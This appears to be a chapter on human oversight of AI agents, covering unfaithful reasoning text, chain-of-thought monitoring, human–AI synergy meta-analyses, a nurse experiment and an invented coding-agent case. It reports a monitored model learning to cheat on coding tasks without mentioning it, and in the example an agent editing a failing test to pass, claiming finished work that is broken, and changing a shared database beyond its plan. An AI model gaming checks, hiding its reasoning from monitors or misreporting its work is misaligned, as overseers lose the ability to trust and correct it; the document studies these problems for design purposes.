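Agents built on language models seem to make transparency easy because they can write out their plans, logs and reasons in ordinary language. In *The Risks, Challenges, and Potential Opportunities With GenAI*, Schaefer, Tomaselli and colleagues (2026) apply Chen's three levels to generative AI in military and emergency work. They propose that language models could translate technical output into explanations and answer an operator's questions. They also warn that easy-to-use tools lead people to confuse using a system with understanding it, and that checking its output takes extra effort. They did not test any of this on users.

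The displays in Mercado's experiment showed a plan as text, icons and a pie chart, but an agent that works for an hour may leave a log of hundreds of steps. Someone has to shorten that log, often with a language model. The log may not show that the agent skipped a step, and the summary may leave out a failure that the log records.

A more serious difficulty is that the reasoning text may be unfaithful, meaning it does not reflect what produced the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note claiming to reveal the correct answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. The unfaithful texts were on average longer than the faithful ones, so length and detail were not a sign of faithfulness.

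In the blood bank's case, the agent might pick the ring road because past drivers usually took it, then give the bridge as its reason. The dispatcher would mistake this explanation for level 2 information and correct a reason that hadn't affected the choice.

Reasoning text can still help people monitor a model. Also in 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to look for cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions and results. But when they trained the monitored model to avoid writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models struggled to hide their aims when a task was too hard to do without written reasoning. A possible explanation for these results is that the text is more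 informative when the model needs it to reach the answer, as it often would to plan a complicated delivery round but not to choose between two roads. All the experiments used models that have since been replaced, so designers should repeat such tests on the model their display will use.

Even faithful text can persuade people without informing them. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made participants rely more on a language model's answers, whether those were right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The same year, Gaole He and colleagues had 248 people use agents that drew up a plan and then carried it out. Participants readily trusted flawed plans that looked plausible. Similarly, in Woods's experiments, annotations on the display did not stop an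 AI system's wrong predictions from misleading nurses.

These results favour showing the dispatcher evidence she can check rather than explanations she can only read. The system around the agent can record which road report the agent opened and when, without relying on the model's own account. A link to that report would let her confirm the closure in a few seconds, whereas a paragraph about how carefully the agent weighed the routes would not.

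Designers can also test the agent's stated reasons before anyone relies on them. They could remove the closure report and rerun the agent several times, since its output varies. If it still chooses the ring road, the closure was probably not the reason for its choice. The final step is to put the display in front of dispatchers, plant a few bad routes, and count how many bad and good routes they reject.

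## Does the pair do better than the person or the machine alone?

Even if the dispatchers reject most of the planted bad routes, the blood bank may not know whether the agent would have done better on its own. To find out, it needs two comparisons. **Augmentation** is the pair's score minus the person's. **Synergy** is the pair's score minus the score of whichever does better alone. If a dispatcher alone picks a good route for 70 trips in 100, the agent alone for 85, and the two together for 80, augmentation is +10 and synergy is −5. A company that measured only augmentation would not see that the pair does worse than the agent alone.

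Augmentation is the right measure when the law, ethics or safety requires a person to do the job, because the only choice is whether to give that person help. Synergy matters when a company could use either the person or the machine alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which the same AI accuracy led to opposite results on two tasks. The participants came from the same pool and used the same interface for both.

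| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Identify birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

Vaccaro's team suspects that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who identified birds well could tell when its answer looked wrong, while those checking hotel reviews had little basis for overruling it.

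### How a pair can score below its better member

Suppose that, on the blood bank's 100 trips, the dispatcher and the agent would both choose well on 60, only the agent on 25, only the dispatcher on 10, and neither on 5. The dispatcher sees both routes and picks one. If she always picked the better route, the pair would choose well on 95 trips.

She could score 80 by accepting the agent's route on 14 of the 25 trips where only the agent is right and keeping her own on 6 of the 10 where only she is right. She would then correct 6 of the agent's errors but reject its route on 11 trips where it was right, which gives the synergy of −5. When the person makes the final choice between two answers, the pair beats the agent only if she corrects more errors than she introduces.

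### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro's team combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which did not involve generative AI. They used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary), with a slight correction for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

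On average, people did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.64), but the pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The pairs did worse than their better member on decision tasks, in which people choose from fixed options (−0.27). They did better on creation tasks, such as writing a text (+0.19), though this gain was not significantly different from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant, but only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks.

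Synergy depended most on whether the person or the AI system was better alone. On average, the pair outperformed the person when the person was better (+0.46) but did worse than the AI system when the system was better (−0.54). Showing people the system's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. The average therefore describes people taking advice, and is weak evidence about people and machines that do different parts of a job. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average synergy of +0.22 was not statistically significant. The results also varied so much that the overall average is a poor guide to any one product.

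Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost none of the same studies. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation, *g* | +0.64 (370 results) | +0.53 (1,955 results) |
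| Synergy, *g* | −0.23 (370 results) | −0.35 (171 results) |

The two synergy figures do not show that pairs are getting worse. Their confidence intervals overlap, and the 2026 figure shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. That figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers had not measured the AI system alone. The 2026 analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models tested were probably well behind current ones.

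Two of its other findings matter to designers. Synergy was higher when the person and machine divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks. Explanations were associated with greater augmentation, unlike in 2024. The researchers treat both findings as hypotheses to test in experiments, because they examined many such factors without correcting for the number of comparisons and because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

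Errors by the agents could also affect the results. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from another company repeat the exercise. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions on which papers to screen in or out, but two models can make the same mistake.

Both analyses may also slightly understate how much pairs gain from working together. Researchers choose the baseline after seeing both members' scores, so they tend to pick a score that was raised by luck. This hardly matters when the person and the machine are 15 points apart, but it can make a small positive synergy look negative when they are nearly equal.

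### Would practice help?

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues argue that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the machine. They recoded the 74 studies from the 2024 analysis and found that the typical experiment had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 studies included conditions with such feedback.

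Synergy averaged +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider in studies that explained the AI system's output, where synergy was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may help mainly when people can find out afterwards whether the advice was right.

The positive figure is uncertain because it comes from 24 results and its interval includes zero. None of the studies varied only the feedback, so those that offered it may also have had easier tasks or more motivated participants.

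Many jobs also lack the immediate, accurate feedback of a laboratory. A nurse who calls a doctor because an AI system predicts a crisis may never learn whether the patient would have recovered anyway. Berger's team accepts that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning. A hospital could still let nurses practice on past cases with known outcomes.

### What wrong predictions did to nurses

Averages can hide the cases that matter most. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods studied this in an experiment published in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. They recruited 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care in a simulated remote-monitoring job. The screen always showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results, and the researchers varied what the AI system added:

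- nothing
- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations that marked the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Good performance meant high concern for patients who had an emergency and low concern for the others.

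*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), an article the researchers wrote for the magazine AI Frontiers, reports that nurses did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The university's announcement rounds these to 50% to 60% better and over 100% worse.

The percentages are relative to how well the nurses distinguished emergencies from other patients without AI. If their unaided ratings averaged 7 for emergencies and 3 for other patients, the gap would be 4 points, and a 60% improvement would widen it to 6.4. A 100% decline would close the gap, and a 120% decline would mean that they worried slightly more about the patients who were not in danger than about the emergencies.

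Neither the nurses nor the algorithm was better on every case. The algorithm did poorly on some patients whom unaided nurses judged easily, so the pair had the complementary strengths that synergy requires. But when the nurses saw the algorithm's misleading predictions for those patients, they misjudged the patients too. Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of predictions, but weaker. Rayo thought the solid red bar showing the prediction had overwhelmed everything else on the screen.

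The researchers say the nurses did not reliably recognise when the predictions were wrong, and that this was not because they tried less hard or deliberately left the decision to the machine. If so, telling nurses to stay alert would not be enough.

A hospital that looked only at average performance could miss the danger. If the tool were at its best for nine patients in ten and at its worst for the tenth, the midpoints of the two ranges would give an average improvement of about 43%, but the tenth patient would be in more danger than without the tool. This calculation is only an illustration, because the experiment did not measure how often a tool in use makes such bad predictions.

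The experiment included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to show whether experienced staff resist bad advice better than students do. Nurses on a ward can also look at the patient, ask a colleague or wait for the next reading, which could help them catch a mistake.

### How Joint Activity Testing works

The three researchers used Joint Activity Testing, a method that the Ohio State laboratory began developing in 2020. Testers choose cases that range from ones the machine handles well to ones where it misleads, and have people work through them with and without the machine. They then plot how well people and machine perform together as the cases get harder. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls the result a joint performance graph. Its main use is to reveal brittleness, a collapse in performance when a case goes beyond what the system can handle.

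Suppose nurses get the same average score with two warning tools. With the first, their performance declines slowly as the tool's predictions get worse. With the second, it stays high and then drops below their unaided score. The average would not reveal this difference, but a graph of performance against prediction quality would show that the second tool needs a safeguard or should not be on the ward.

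According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), the researchers say that organisations using AI in safety-critical work should, at a minimum, test people and AI together and include cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. They also warn against just patching each failure found in testing, because other failures will remain and a patch can introduce new ones. They would rather help staff recognise and recover from unexpected errors.

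The method is slow and expensive compared with running an algorithm on stored data. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) notes that most AI needs many test points, while people can work through only a small number of cases. In the nurse experiment, 462 participants could provide about 4,600 ratings, but these covered only ten patients. The ratings are strong evidence about how people respond to those patients and weaker evidence about how they respond to other patients.

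Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, say they designed the method to help predict responses to untested situations. This is reasonable when the new cases are difficult in the same way as the tested ones. A graph of how nurses cope with increasingly misleading predictions would not show what they do when the screen freezes. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of such approaches, calls the laboratory's work promising but not yet definitive.

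### Other trials with clinicians

Earlier experiments found the same asymmetry. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing invented AI advice. Correct advice raised correct diagnoses of everyday cases from 73.6% to 86.8%. Wrong advice lowered correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points, and the doctors became slightly more confident. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians choosing antidepressants were right 36% of the time without a recommendation, and 26% of the time when they saw a wrong one with an explanation of the features it was based on.

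The pair can do better than either member alone when the clinicians are the stronger member. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* compared medical experts, a language model and the two together on 200 cases. The experts beat the model on all four parts of the task. With its help, they did not diagnose much more accurately, but they gained 10.7% on recognising uncertain cases, 14.6% on explaining the diagnosis and 26.3% on explaining the uncertainty. These gains count as synergy because the experts were already better than the model. If only the final diagnosis had been scored, the model would have seemed to barely help.

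The broader evidence on language models in medicine is mixed. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in studies that tested both, clinicians with a model did not always outperform the model alone. The quality of clinical documents improved, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%. The three studies that measured time found no overall saving.

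People's own impressions are a poor substitute for such measurements. Morey, Rayo and Woods point to a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have changed a great deal since then, so the measured slowdown is out of date.

There is much less evidence about agents that carry out several steps during real work. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 reports and found 13 that met its criteria for agentic behaviour. Only two of those evaluated nurses and AI in live workflows. Most of the other reports covered simulations, stored data or robot demonstrations, which cannot show whether nurses catch an agent's mistakes during a shift.

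### When the machine replaces a team member

An employer may want to know whether a machine can take over one of the roles in a team. Mustafa Demir and colleagues compared all-human teams with teams that included a synthetic teammate. According to Gao and colleagues' summary of the 2017 findings, the mixed teams could match teams of non-experts but not teams of experts.

The baseline in this comparison is another team, so it measures neither augmentation nor synergy. It is still useful to an employer who cannot fill a post, because a machine that performs like a novice may be better than leaving the post empty, but worse than a trained colleague. The result is now mainly of historical interest. Learning whether better conversation has also improved coordination would require repeating the comparison with a current language model.

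### What the results mean for joint cognitive systems theory

The nurse experiment supports the theory's main claim about method, that analysts should study person and machine as one unit. Separate tests would have shown that the algorithm and the nurses had different strengths, and a hospital might have expected the nurses to make up for the algorithm's weaknesses. Only the joint test showed that the algorithm could make the nurses worse at what they did well alone.

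The meta-analyses give less support to the claim that a well-designed partnership outperforms its members, since most of the pairs did not. A defender of the claim could answer that having a machine advise and a person decide is a poor design, and the better results from dividing the work are consistent with that. Testing this defence would require an experiment in which the same people and the same AI system work under both arrangements.

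These experiments leave the theory's account of control largely untested. The nurses rated old cases, so they could not affect the patients or recover from a bad decision. A better test would let simulated patients deteriorate after a wrong rating and measure how long the nurses took to notice and change course. It could also show whether a misleading prediction pushed the nurses into Hollnagel's opportunistic mode.

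### What happens when the machine gets better?

Improving the agent can raise augmentation and lower synergy at the same time. Suppose the blood bank's agent now chooses well on 97 trips in 100, and the dispatcher alone still chooses well on 70. Both are right on 69 trips, only the agent on 28, only the dispatcher on 1, and neither on 2. If the pair scores 90, augmentation has risen from +10 to +20, but synergy has fallen from −5 to −7. The dispatcher can now correct the agent on only one trip, so wrongly overruling it on two is enough to make the pair worse than the agent alone.

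The 2024 meta-analysis found this pattern across experiments. When the AI system was better than the person, augmentation was larger, at +0.74, and synergy was negative. However, a person who performs worse than the machine can still improve the result if she knows something it does not. The dispatcher who knows that the bridge has reopened can improve the plan of an agent that is better than she is at everything else. The blood bank could ask her to report such facts instead of approving every route.

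The agent may also be unable to do the whole job alone. Somebody has to load the van and tell the agent that a hospital has called. Vaccaro and colleagues excluded tasks that a person and a machine could only do together, so their averages do not cover such work.

They also point out that a person may be worth including to prevent rare, costly errors, even if average accuracy falls. Suppose the agent's three mistakes in 100 trips are two late deliveries, which cost one unit each, and the loss of a rare blood type, which costs 50. The agent alone costs 52 units. The dispatcher wrongly changes four good routes, which adds four late deliveries, but she has some chance *c* of preventing the loss. The cost with her is 6 + 50(1 − *c*), which is below 52 whenever *c* is more than 8%. If the loss cost only 5 units, she would have to prevent it more than 80% of the time to be worth including, even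 without counting her wages.

The blood bank cannot assume a value for *c*. The nurses were most likely to make mistakes when the machine did, and a dispatcher who sees one serious error in 100 trips gets little practice at spotting such errors. The managers would have to plant enough serious errors in a simulation to measure how many she catches, and repeat the test when a new model replaces the old one.

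## How would an analyst apply the frameworks to a coding agent?

A software company that plants errors to see how many its staff catch when a developer hands a change in a large program to a coding agent has to decide which errors to plant and when somebody could notice them. An analyst can help with these decisions by applying the frameworks to one job from start to finish. The job analysed here is invented, but each step draws on studies published in 2026 of how people supervise such agents.

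### Seven stages of supervision

Park and colleagues watched 19 developers, each with at least three years' experience, use their usual agent for about 40 minutes on a task from their own project. The developers thought aloud as they worked, then drew a diagram of how they supervise the agent. The researchers compared the diagrams with the recordings to arrive at the seven stages below, which revise Sheridan's five.

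| Stage | What the developer does | Nearest stage in Sheridan's account |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, the limits and the criteria for success, often revising them with the agent | Plan, and the first Teach |
| Monitor | Reads the agent's reasoning, commands and changes as it works | Monitor |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | None |
| Review | Reads the finished changes, runs tests and tries the feature | Part of Monitor |
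| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Teach, after intervening |
| Manual fix | Corrects the code by hand | Intervene |
| Update assets (optional) | Records lessons in files that guide the agent next time | Learn |

A developer who finds a fault during review either instructs the agent again or fixes the code by hand, and then reviews the result. A developer who sees a fundamental mistake while monitoring stops the agent and goes back to planning.

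Planning now includes most of the teaching, because the agent works directly from the written plan. If the developer leaves something out of the plan, she has no later instruction-writing step in which she might notice the omission. Learning has also changed, because Sheridan's supervisor remembered what went wrong, while these developers often record the lesson in a file that the agent reads before the next job. The file may prevent the same mistake without improving anyone's mental model of the agent.

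The researchers explained Sheridan's framework to the participants before they drew their diagrams, which may have made the diagrams resemble it. Forty minutes is also shorter than many real projects.

Park's team then used the seven stages to analyse 102 threads, with 12,912 comments, that developers posted on Reddit between May and August 2026. Three demands recurred across several stages: keeping the agent's work in line with what the developers wanted, holding the code to a higher standard than "it works", and continuing to understand code they had not written. The researchers selected the threads that were most informative about supervision, so these developers have probably thought about it more than most.

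### What developers watch and what they let through

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the company where the researchers worked. The developers worked on settings and plans before the agent started and reviewed its output afterwards, but they rarely watched it run. The researchers suspect this was because the developers had cut the work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly.

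By contrast, a later survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), found that 57% of 203 developers questioned in August and September 2026 said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Respondents may overstate how closely they watch, or may count a quick glance as watching. Some of Park's participants alternated between monitoring and waiting during a single run, which would fit both results.

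Developers in the survey most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Most wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%).

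*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) reports a smaller survey of 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their understanding of the codebase. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The survey guided the design of a prototype agent, so it is more useful for deciding what to ask about than for estimating how common each view is.

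Reviewing is hard because the developer did not write the code. One person Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. After each correction, developers felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have altered something else, so they took shortcuts. Some assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or that passing tests proved the code was correct. Some skimmed the agent's summaries, or trusted the agent when it used a programming language they did not know.

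Reviewing code is also a different job from approving the agent's actions, such as running a command or reading a file of passwords, which may leave no trace in the code. Of the developers who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who had not (70% against 43%), so warnings alone may achieve little. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since many actions are familiar and harmless.

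Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks agreed more often (a rank correlation of 0.24), as did those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding (0.22). These correlations are weak, and the cause is unclear. Demanding supervision may lead people to approve code they don't understand, or not understanding the code may make supervision more demanding. The quality of the sample is also uncertain, because the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, failed attention checks and suspiciously fast answers.

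### A right answer from the wrong method

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across flies. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it looked at how the agent had reached the answer.

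Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Some programming languages number the first video frame 0 and others number it 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting will shift every label by one frame, and the graph will still look plausible. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so Ryo, the lead researcher, first checked that their lines on the graph did too. This check would not catch a one-frame shift, so he also had to confirm that the files shared a timeline.

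The laboratory's staff were studying the agents, so they had more reason to look for faults than a scientist with a deadline would. The cases show that a correct-looking result is poor evidence that the method was sound, though they do not show how often such errors occur. In software, passing tests can mislead in the same way.

### The job, and where the system ends

Suppose an online shop deletes a customer's account as soon as the customer asks. Its managers now want to wait 30 days in case the customer changes their mind. At 13:00 a developer gives the job to a coding agent. Her plan reads "keep the account for 30 days, then delete it", and the change has to be ready for a release at 16:00. The codebase has 4,000 files, and she wrote few of the ones relevant to this change.

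At 14:15, while she is helping a colleague, the agent asks permission to rename a column in a test database. She approves. At 15:40 it reports that it has changed 14 files and that all 212 tests pass. Three things have gone wrong:

- The shop must erase saved card details at once, and one of the tests checked this. The agent applied the 30-day delay to the cards as well and changed the test to match.
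- A program that sends advertising every night still emails everyone in the customer records, including people waiting for deletion. The agent never opened it, and no test covers it.
- Four other developers share the test database, and their code no longer works because it uses the column's old name.

A good agent might avoid all three. But 41% of the developers in Wu's survey said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken, so the example is plausible.

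The analyst first draws the system's boundary based on the function to explain, which is changing how the shop deletes accounts without harming customers or colleagues. The boundary has to include more than the developer and the agent, because the tests, the agent's permission settings and the shared database also affect the result. The analyst includes these and the four colleagues. The company that supplies the agent stays outside, so the analyst treats an update to its model as a disturbance the system has to cope with.

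The permission settings also matter because someone other than the developer may have chosen them. One developer told Dhanorkar's team that another group in the company had installed the agent and probably chosen its model. An analyst who considered only the developer and the agent would hold her responsible for choices she had not made. Passi and Singh likewise argue that the firms that build and deploy agents share responsibility for oversight.

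### What the developer has to decide and know

The analyst would normally interview developers about their goals. Here the three demands from the Reddit threads can stand in for interviews. The developer wants the change to do what the managers meant, she wants the rest of the shop to go on working, and she wants her team to understand the new code. These goals lead to five decisions:

- whether the plan is complete enough to hand over
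- whether to watch the agent, leave it or stop it
- whether to approve a particular action
- whether to accept the finished work, send it back or fix it by hand
- what to record for the next job

The table sets out what these decisions require, using Endsley's three levels and her three areas of awareness.

| Level | The task | The agent | The division of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Perceive | Which files and tests have changed | What it is doing, what it has read and what it is asking to do | Which actions it can take without asking |
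| 2. Understand | Whether each changed test follows from the 30-day rule or hides a fault | Whether it is still following the plan, and whether it has read enough of the code | Which parts nobody has checked, such as the effect on the shared database |
| 3. Project | What customers will receive after tonight's release | What else it may change if she asks for a correction | Who would notice a fault after the release, and who could undo it |

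According to Passi and Singh, agents often show their current plan and a running log of their actions, partly because builders can display these easily. These displays help with the first row of the table but much less with the other two. Wu's respondents had the most trouble with similar things. Over half found it very or extremely demanding to understand code they had not written (59%), to track changes across files, sessions or agents (58%) and to deal with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

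Using Xu's human-AI joint cognitive systems framework, the analyst would also examine what the agent itself detected, concluded and predicted. The system's records show that the agent never opened the advertising program, so that error began in its search. The agent did open the card test, which contained the relevant rule, but changed the rule anyway. A better search would have prevented the advertising error, and asking the developer would have prevented the card error.

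### Who depends on whom

The next table applies the interdependence analysis from coactive design. Its ratings are the analyst's guesses about this invented agent, and a real team would test them.

| Subtask | Agent performs, developer supports | Developer performs, agent supports | What the pair needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what the 30-day rule covers | Agent needs her help, because the plan does not mention cards | Developer can do it but may forget cases; agent can list them | Directability: the agent asks about unclear cases, and she can change the plan |
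| Find all the code that uses customer records | Agent is fast but may stop too early; developer can name old programs | Developer is slow and likely to miss some; agent can search | Observability: she can see where the agent has and has not looked |
| Edit the code | Agent can do it, with occasional faults; developer can catch some | Developer can do it slowly; agent saves time | Predictability: the agent stays within the files in the plan or asks first |
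| Update and run the tests | Agent runs them reliably but may weaken one; developer can judge each change | Developer judges well if she has time; agent can run them | Observability: she can see which tests changed, and how |
| Change the shared database | Agent cannot see who else uses it; her help is essential | Developer can do it after asking colleagues; agent can draft the command | Observability and directability: she sees the effect in advance and can block it |

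The pair has a hard dependency on the developer for the meaning of the rule and for the shared database. Neither takes much of her time, but she gave each less attention in the example than she gave the agent's edits. She could have left checking those edits largely to the tests if the tests had been sound. Judging by the table, she would probably do better to spend more effort at 13:00 and 14:15 and less at 15:40.

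Some developers already do something similar. In Reddit threads that Park's team read, some described writing down which files the agent could touch and what it must leave alone. Others asked the agent to interview them about a feature until no questions were left. These reports come from people who liked the method, and Park's team suggests testing whether more planning reduces later correction.

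### Twenty minutes before the release

At 15:40 the developer has 900 changed lines to review. If she reads 20 lines a minute, she needs 45 minutes and has 20.

By Hollnagel's criteria, her control has shifted from tactical to opportunistic mode. At 13:00 she had several goals, enough time and a plan. Now she has two goals, a release on time and passing tests. She judges the work by one visible sign, whether the tests pass, and when they do, she does what she usually does.

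Suppose she then notices that the confirmation email gives the wrong date. She asks the agent to correct it, and the correction breaks two tests. At 15:55 she types "fix the tests" without reading what the agent has changed, and after the next failure she sends another hurried prompt. Each round leaves more unread code and less time to read it. She is close to scrambled mode and has not asked whether the release could wait until tomorrow.

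An analyst should not classify every shortcut as opportunistic control. If the developer had decided at 13:00 to read only the changed tests and the database command, and had set aside time for both, the same skimming would be part of a plan. A screen recording would look much the same either way, so the analyst has to ask the developer beforehand what she intends to check. Dhanorkar's team described the shortcuts in their interviews as necessary adaptations, and some were probably planned.

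Splitting the job would help more than telling her to be careful. If the agent delivered three pieces of 300 lines at 14:00, 14:50 and 15:40, each would take 15 minutes to review. The total would still be 45 minutes, but only 15 of them would fall after 15:40. However, she would be interrupted twice more during the afternoon, and a fault that involves two pieces might be harder to spot. Developers in Dhanorkar's interviews also broke up tasks, partly to keep each change small enough to test separately.

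### What the interface should provide

Five design requirements follow from the tables and the timeline.

1. **Ask about unclear cases before editing.** The agent should list what the plan does not settle, such as saved cards. In Wu's survey, 66% of those who had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others.
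2. **Show the limits of the search.** The display should list programs that use customer records and that the agent has not opened. The software around the agent should compile the list from the code itself.
3. **Separate changed tests from changed code.** For each changed test, the developer should see what it required before and what it requires now. She could then read three tests in a few minutes, even if she had no time for all 900 lines.
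4. **Preview actions that affect other people, and enforce refusals.** Before approving the database command, she should see that four colleagues use the column. If she refuses, the software should block the command, whatever the agent does next.
5. **Mark what has changed since the last review.** After a correction, she should be able to read only the new changes.

In a small demonstration of enforcement, Shukla and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a file of written instructions from an imaginary cautious developer. It asked about two of the four changes that needed her approval. Their prototype, which uses software outside the model to decide when to ask, asked about all four but also raised two unnecessary questions. This was a single run with simulated preferences, and another language model judged which changes needed approval, so it shows only that an agent can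 fail to follow a written rule.

Wu's team found some indirect support for previews. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve four types of risky action without close review. This may be because careful people do both, and the researchers say it is still an open question whether previews would improve decisions or only raise confidence. When they asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, 66% of 175 answers mentioned more reliable work, 35% mentioned seeing what the agent was doing and why, 34% mentioned firmer limits, and 19% mentioned ways to undo or contain its mistakes.

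Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene effectively only with enough knowledge of the agent, observation of its actions and control over it. They found that builders tend to offer approval prompts and pause buttons but neglect knowledge and observation. The developer in the example had an approval prompt at 14:15 but lacked the information that would have made her refuse.

### Six questions for a pause in the work

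To test a new interface, the analyst could have developers do this job on a copy of the codebase with the three faults planted. At 15:55, before a developer accepts the work, the analyst would stop the session, hide the screen and ask six questions.

| Question | What it tests | Correct answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Which existing tests did the agent change? | Task, level 1 | Two that expected immediate deletion, and the card test |
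| When will the shop erase a customer's saved card details? | Task, level 2 | After 30 days, which breaks the shop's rule |
| What will the shop send tonight to a customer who asked for deletion today? | Task, level 3 | The advertising email |
| Which programs that use customer records has the agent read? | Agent, level 1 | All except the advertising program |
| If you asked the agent to correct the card rule now, which files would it change? | Agent, level 3 | The analyst finds out by running the agent several times from this point |
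| Who has checked how the database change affects other developers? | Division of work, level 2 | Nobody |

The wording of the questions should not reveal the faults. A developer asked "Which program did the agent miss?" would learn that it had missed one. Even neutral questions may prompt her to look again, so the analyst should end the session after asking them. To count how many faults people catch unaided, the analyst should use other participants, whose sessions are not paused.

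The analyst should also record "I don't know" separately from a wrong answer, because a developer who does not know what the shop will send tonight may check, while one who is wrongly sure it will send nothing has no reason to.

The remedy would depend on the answers. A developer who read every changed line could answer the questions about tests and cards correctly but get the one about tonight's email wrong, because the advertising program contains no changed lines. She would need a list of the programs the agent had not opened, since reviewing the changes more carefully would not help.

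### What each framework found and what neither did

Using joint cognitive systems theory, the analyst examined the permission settings and the shared database, which might have seemed like background to someone who looked only at what the developer knew. The analyst also found that the developer had 20 minutes for 45 minutes of reading. An awareness test would have recorded her wrong answers at 15:55, but the remedy was to arrange the work differently at 13:00. The analyst could not use the theory to distinguish her mistake about the cards from her ignorance of the advertising program.

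Situation awareness theory distinguished them, but only because both were on the analyst's list of what she should know. The advertising program is in the table only because the analyst planted the fault. In a real codebase of 4,000 files, perhaps nobody would know that such a program exists, and the analyst could leave it out just as the agent did.

Neither framework specifies which methods are acceptable. The fruit-fly agent got a good number with a procedure no biologist would defend, and understanding why that mattered required a biologist's knowledge. Similarly, an analyst of a coding agent needs developers to say when changing a test is legitimate.

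Both frameworks also focus on one job, but some problems build up over many jobs. In Wu's survey, 65% of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. A developer could answer all six questions correctly every week and still find after a year that few people in her team could repair the program without the agent.

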